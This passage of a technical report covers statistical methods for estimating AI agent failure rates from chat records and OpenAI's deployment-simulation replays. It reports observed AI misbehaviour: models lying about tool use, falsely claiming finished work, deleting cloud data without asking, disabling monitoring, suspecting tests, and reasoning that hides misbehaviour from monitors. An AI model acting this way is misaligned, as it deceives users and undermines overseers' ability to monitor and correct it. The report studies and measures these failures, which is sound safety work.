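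The table applies the limit to the developer's claim of at most 100 failures per 100,000 tasks, with a goal of 10. It assumes a very large chat record with no failures, drawn in the same proportions as agent tasks.

| Belief that agent use is no worse than chat | Failure-free agent tasks needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

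This method requires the developer to state a probability that agent use is no worse than chat, and anyone who disagrees can calculate how many failure-free agent tasks their own probability would require. Each doubling of the odds against the premise adds about 770 tasks. An optimist at 90% and a sceptic at 50% could settle the matter by running 3,270 tasks without a failure, even if they never agreed about chat. A power prior's discount also quantifies the doubt, but it is harder to say what would make a discount of 0.01 right or wrong.

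The table also shows when to leave the chat record out. If the developer's belief is below about 56%, it needs more agent tasks than the 3,000 that the rule of three requires without chat evidence. At 95% it needs no agent tests, so the whole claim depends on whether the developer can defend that figure.

### What could support the premise for agents

Salako and colleagues recommend basing $\varphi$ on a prudent reading of the history of similar systems. For chat and agents, the closest we have to such a history is the experiment on eight open models, all of which refused fewer harmful requests when they had tools. If we treat the models as independent examples, finding none whose agent did as well as its chat assistant puts an upper limit of 31% on $\varphi$, at 95% confidence. At that value the developer would need about 4,160 agent tasks. To support a $\varphi$ of 95% from history alone,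 it would need 59 models in a row whose agents were no worse than their chat assistants.

Those eight results come from harmful test requests, so they may make ordinary use look worse than it is. A developer could instead count how often its own earlier models did no worse as agents than as chat assistants, using failures common enough to measure in both settings.

Unconditional improvement is even harder to defend. Among the eight models, the one that failed least often in chat had the largest relative increase with tools, and the one that failed most often had the smallest. Part of this is arithmetic, because the second model failed so often in chat that its failure rate could rise at most 3.6-fold before reaching 100%. But a developer could also train a model to refuse in text so thoroughly that its chat record showed no failures, without changing what it does with tools. Salako and colleagues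 expect readers to find it absurd that an almost perfect A should come with an inadequate B, but this is a realistic possibility for chat and agents.

A system's design sometimes supports the premise better than history does. In one of the paper's scenarios, an independent safety monitor is added to an existing system. The new system then fails only on demands where the old one also failed, so its failure rate cannot be higher unless the monitor itself causes failures. This argument does not fit a move from chat to agents, which adds ways to do harm, but it does fit a developer that has a record from an unrestricted agent and wants to release a version that cannot make payments. The earlier finding that blocking forbidden calls did not detectably change how often models attempted them is some evidence that the restriction would not make the model act more recklessly.

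Another scenario is a stress test, which includes a larger share of the most failure-prone demands than real use does. If each kind of demand fails at the same rate in both, the test's overall failure rate cannot be lower than the rate in use. Ordinary chat is not a stress test for agents, because it contains far fewer risky requests about money, but the developer could select a harsher sample, such as only the chats about money. In the original worked example, the 10,000 money chats fail at a rate of 100 per 100,000. The agent rate is lower, at 93.1 per 100,000, even though it assumes that tools triple the failures on money tasks.

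With that sample, the premise would still hold after a 3.2-fold increase in failures on money tasks, but the claim would be weaker. Ten failures in 10,000 chats are compatible with a rate of up to 184 per 100,000, so the sample cannot support a limit of 100 per 100,000.

### A separate failure rate for each driving condition

The methods so far give each setting a single failure rate. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) objects that a mile on an empty motorway and a mile in heavy city traffic carry different risks. Popov's multivariate model has a separate accident rate for each driving condition and a probability distribution for the share of miles driven in each. The model combines these into an overall rate using the case-mix formula at the start of the report, but treats both the shares and the rates as uncertain.

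Each mile updates the shares, and it also updates the accident rate for the condition in which the car drove it.

In an invented example with five conditions, the assessor expects 10% of miles to fall in the most dangerous one. Five cars then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of those miles in that condition. The table shows how confident the assessor is that the overall accident rate is at most 3 per 1,000 miles.

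| Method | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 82% |
| Afterwards, one rate for all miles | 91% |
| Afterwards, conservative Bayesian inference | 93% |
| Afterwards, a separate rate for each condition | 76% |

The expected accident rate falls in all five conditions. In the most dangerous one, it drops from 6.6 to 4.7 per 1,000 miles. But the expected share of miles in that condition rises from 10% to 23%, so the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 per 1,000 miles. If the assessor had kept the original shares, the expected overall rate would have fallen to 1.95.

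The result depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving. If the company had deliberately sent the cars to dangerous roads, the 127 miles would not be evidence of where customers will drive, and the assessor should leave the shares unchanged. Popov also concludes from the example that conservative Bayesian inference does not guarantee a conservative answer. That conclusion is fair and consistent with the theorems, which establish the worst case only among priors for a single, unchanging rate.

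An agent pilot with no failures could have the same effect. Suppose the developer expects 30% of agent tasks to concern money and gives its expected mix the weight of 100 tasks. It then runs a pilot of 300 tasks with no failures, but 150 of the tasks concern money and only 30 are writing tasks. The expected share of money tasks rises to 45%. Even if chat and agents fail equally often on each kind of task, and the pilot slightly lowers the estimated failure rate for money tasks, the estimated agent failure rate rises from 33.1 to about 47 per 100,000. A developer that recorded only the number of tasks and failures would have become more confident.

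The share of each condition and the failure rate within it can also come from different records. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) estimates accident rates from the whole fleet but takes the mix of conditions from each car's own driving. An AI developer could do the same for each customer. With the chat failure rates, a customer whose tasks are 60% money, 30% programming and 10% writing would have a failure rate of 61.6 per 100,000, nearly twice the average.

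Popov notes that reusing the rates helps little when the new setting includes conditions for which nobody has data. Data from moderate climates, for example, may include nothing like polar weather. For the developer, "money, with tools" is such a condition. The model treats the rates for different conditions as independent, so even a million chats without tools would not change the developer's prior estimate for that condition.

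Popov accepts that independence may be hard to justify and suggests modelling the dependence between conditions, as the between-context spread does in a hierarchical model. Using one rate for all conditions is the opposite extreme from independence, since it counts each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition. A developer that pools its chats and agent tasks and reports a single failure rate makes the same assumption.

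## Replaying real usage through a new model

All the methods so far use outcomes the developer already has. A developer that has also kept the conversations can produce new outcomes by running a different model on them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on OpenAI's traffic and called it *deployment simulation*. Like Anthropic's argument from similarity, deployment simulation uses an older model's record to judge a newer one, but it measures how the new model behaves instead of assuming that the two are alike.

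### How deployment simulation works

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message (the *opening*) and removes everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer fixes a grading prompt for each category of misbehaviour, and a language model grades the replies. The share of replies in a category is the forecast for that category.
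5. After release, the same graders score a sample of the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the rates.

Let $h$ be an opening. The new model's failure rate after release is

$$\sum_h P_{\text{new}}(h)\,P(Y=1\mid h,\text{new model}).$$

The simulation measures the second factor by running the new model. For the first, it substitutes $P_{\text{old}}(h)$, the openings from the old model's use. Reweighting instead corrects the mix of cases and borrows the failure rates. The simulation therefore allows the two models to fail at different rates in the same context, but it requires openings to stay similar after the release. Moving the same model from chat to agents changes the openings, which breaks that requirement.

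Even within chat, the match is imperfect because the old model wrote the earlier replies in each opening. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished work.

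Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale. Some categories are a hundred times more common than others, so even a forecast that only gets their order roughly right will correlate well. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and 0.87 with the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

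Predicting which rates will rise and which will fall is a harder test of the simulation. In 13 cases, forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), while OpenAI's existing test, which uses conversations where earlier models misbehaved, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the existing test's six misses were ties, because no model produced extremist content on it. Only four of the 13 changes came from GPT-5.4. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

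The main preregistered hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The data did not support it (p = 0.66). The table, drawn from the paper's appendix, shows some of the successes and failures, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
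| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they rose. It did worst on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it tripled, leaving the forecast 21 times too low.

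Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5-fold. That comparison favours the simulation, because a category enters the group only if the previous rate was wrong by at least that much. The simulation beat the previous rate in three of the other nine categories. A developer doesn't know before release which group a category will fall into.

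The way the study was run is also a reason for some caution. Williams and colleagues improved their software after GPT-5.4's release, though before they looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found that they had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. Correcting it raised the p-value of the main test from 0.20 to 0.66. They disclose all this. They also found that the simulation forecast rates better than the existing test (p = 0.047), but they decline to call that result confirmatory.

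Forecasts and outcomes also depend on the same grader. If it misses a type of failure in both, the forecast and observed rates will agree and the failure will stay hidden.

### Where the errors came from

After release, a developer can also replay the new model on openings from its own traffic. Write $r(\text{new}\to\text{old})$ for the new model's rate on the old model's openings, $r(\text{new}\to\text{new})$ for its rate on its own openings, and $r(\text{new})$ for its actual rate. Then

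$$\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new})}=\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{old})}{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}\times\frac{r(\text{new}\to\text{new})}{r(\text{new})}.$$

The left side is the total error of the forecast. The first factor on the right is the error from using old openings. The second factor is the error from the simulated environment, because the model and the openings are the same and only the surrounding software differs. The two errors can partly cancel.

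For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking forecast was wrong by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, and they say they have since fixed this.

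This is encouraging for forecasts from one chat model to the next, but it does not show that openings matter little in general, because these openings came from the same product a few months apart and had little chance to differ. The largest error was in calculator hacking, which is a misuse of a tool, and that is a bad sign for a developer interested in agents.

Even within the same product, conversation openings change over time. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that they should probably have used only the most recent conversations.

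### A test with older, public conversations

Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 in which people used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free. The openings of these conversations differ much more from current use than those in recent ChatGPT traffic. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for the recent traffic. Using WildChat, they identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

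So a shift of two or three years in how people chat made predictions only moderately less accurate on average, but the effect was uneven. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, picked out six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misreporting finished work, and report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other categories. The same post gives an average error of only 3.6-fold for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the two figures must use different measures, and the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

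The outcomes in this test still came from ChatGPT, which handles far fewer agent tasks than a coding agent does. If old chats predict tool-related failures poorly in a chat product, they are unlikely to predict them better in an agent.

### Simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because each step depends on files, websites and other systems that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the tool responses.

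They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A separate model then compared a real ending with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material and 49.5% when the simulator had all of it, where 50% would mean perfect imitation.

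That is strong evidence of realism, but a simulator can pass this test and still miss rare failures. If an agent fails in one session in 1,000, always after an unusual tool error that the simulator never produces, the simulation would miss every failure. A judge that recognised all of those sessions as real and guessed on the rest would still choose the simulated ending 49.95% of the time.

Such a gap could plausibly arise with tool errors. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour, which is one reason they let the simulator see the errors in the original session. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that this explains why they voiced such suspicions less often in replays without simulated tools than in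 real use. If so, those replays contained too few errors and surprises, and would tend to make a model look safer than it is.

When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones. The sessions came from OpenAI's staff and already involved an agent, so this is evidence about replacing one agent's model with another. The researchers warn against reading their results as "evidence of robustness to any step-changes in model affordances" (sudden changes in what a model can do), and giving tools to a chat assistant is such a change.

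### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI has kept using the method but has published little on whether the later forecasts came true. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the forecasts for GPT-5.5 could not be fairly checked because the simulation software had changed too much. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own chats, the median error was 1.2-fold for forbidden content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour.

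For the coding agent, the simulation indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring, would be more frequent with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This agreement is the best evidence so far that replay can forecast an agent's behaviour, although the card gives no figures for the comparison.

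OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The gap is unlikely to be chance, but two other findings in the card make it harder to interpret.

One is that Astra more often suspected a test. Its reasoning showed this suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. In the ChatGPT study, by contrast, GPT-5.2 classified replays as tests about as often as real conversations (5.1% and 5.4%). The gap between Astra and Sol remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model expressed suspicion, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

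The other is that the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. If the monitor was less than half as likely to catch a serious failure by Astra as one by Sol, the two models' true rates of serious failure could be equal.

Independent evidence is scarce, partly because outsiders cannot replay private traffic. No outside group appears to have published a replication since June. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a related practice at the bank Nubank, which tests customer-service agents on simulated conversations with synthetic tool responses. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration before they reached customers. But Nubank uses the tests only to choose which versions to try live, and relies on the live trials to learn how those versions affect customers.

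### Failures too rare for the sample

A replay can find only failures that occur in the openings it samples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to extrapolate from a small test to a larger number of requests. Their method uses the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour, which researchers can estimate by sampling many replies to it. A request that produced a refusal may still have a small chance of producing harm. Let $p_n$ be the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the theory of extreme values suggests that for large $n$

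$$-\log p_n\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then shrinks $-\log p_n$ by the same factor. The researchers fit the constants to the ten riskiest requests in the test.

For example, suppose that one request in 100 has a chance of harm above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a chance above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its size. If the same factor applies to each further tenfold increase in requests, the exponent falls to 2.67 at 10,000 requests and 1.78 at 100,000. The developer should therefore expect the riskiest of 100,000 requests to produce harm about 1.7% of the time, although no request in a test of 1,000 would have come close to that.

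Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though a model's answers may not reflect what it would do as an agent.

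Jones and colleagues studied only changes in the number of requests, not the type of request, so a curve fitted to chats would not forecast the worst case for agents.

More recent work aims to estimate tail risks more efficiently. Williams and colleagues cite Jones's method and a 2026 paper by Angell and colleagues, *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could oversample dangerous openings and then correct for the oversampling, which amounts to importance weighting. They add that even this approach would fail if new abilities created risks that the old openings did not bring out.

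### Replaying chats with the tools switched on

OpenAI replayed chats only as chats and agent tasks only as agent tasks. A developer could instead take openings from real chats, give the model its agent instructions and simulated tools, and grade what it does next. This would be a matched test on requests written by ordinary users instead of researchers. It would also measure failure rates when the model has tools, which the chat record lacks. The developer could then reweight those rates to match the mix of requests in agent use.

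In the worked example, the fictitious developer has 10,000 chats about money, accounts or personal records. If tools triple these chats' failure rate to 300 per 100,000, replaying all 10,000 would produce about 30 failures. If the developer saw exactly 30, and the other kinds of case failed as often as in chat, the estimated agent rate would be 93.1 per 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 64 to 132. Reweighting the original chat outcomes gave 33.1.

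The simulated tools would probably be less realistic than in OpenAI's coding experiment. An ordinary chat has no files or past tool results for the simulator to use, and without such material the simulated coding sessions passed as real only 11.6% of the time. The replay would also begin at the start of a task, so it could not show how the model behaves after two hundred tool results unless the simulation ran that far, and the simulator's errors could build up by then.

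Overlap also remains a problem. Under the finer classification used earlier, only 500 of the 10,000 money chats are instructions to move money, yet such instructions make up 27% of agent tasks. Replaying each of the 500 openings twenty times would give the developer a more precise failure rate for those openings, but it would not test any kind of instruction that chat users never give.
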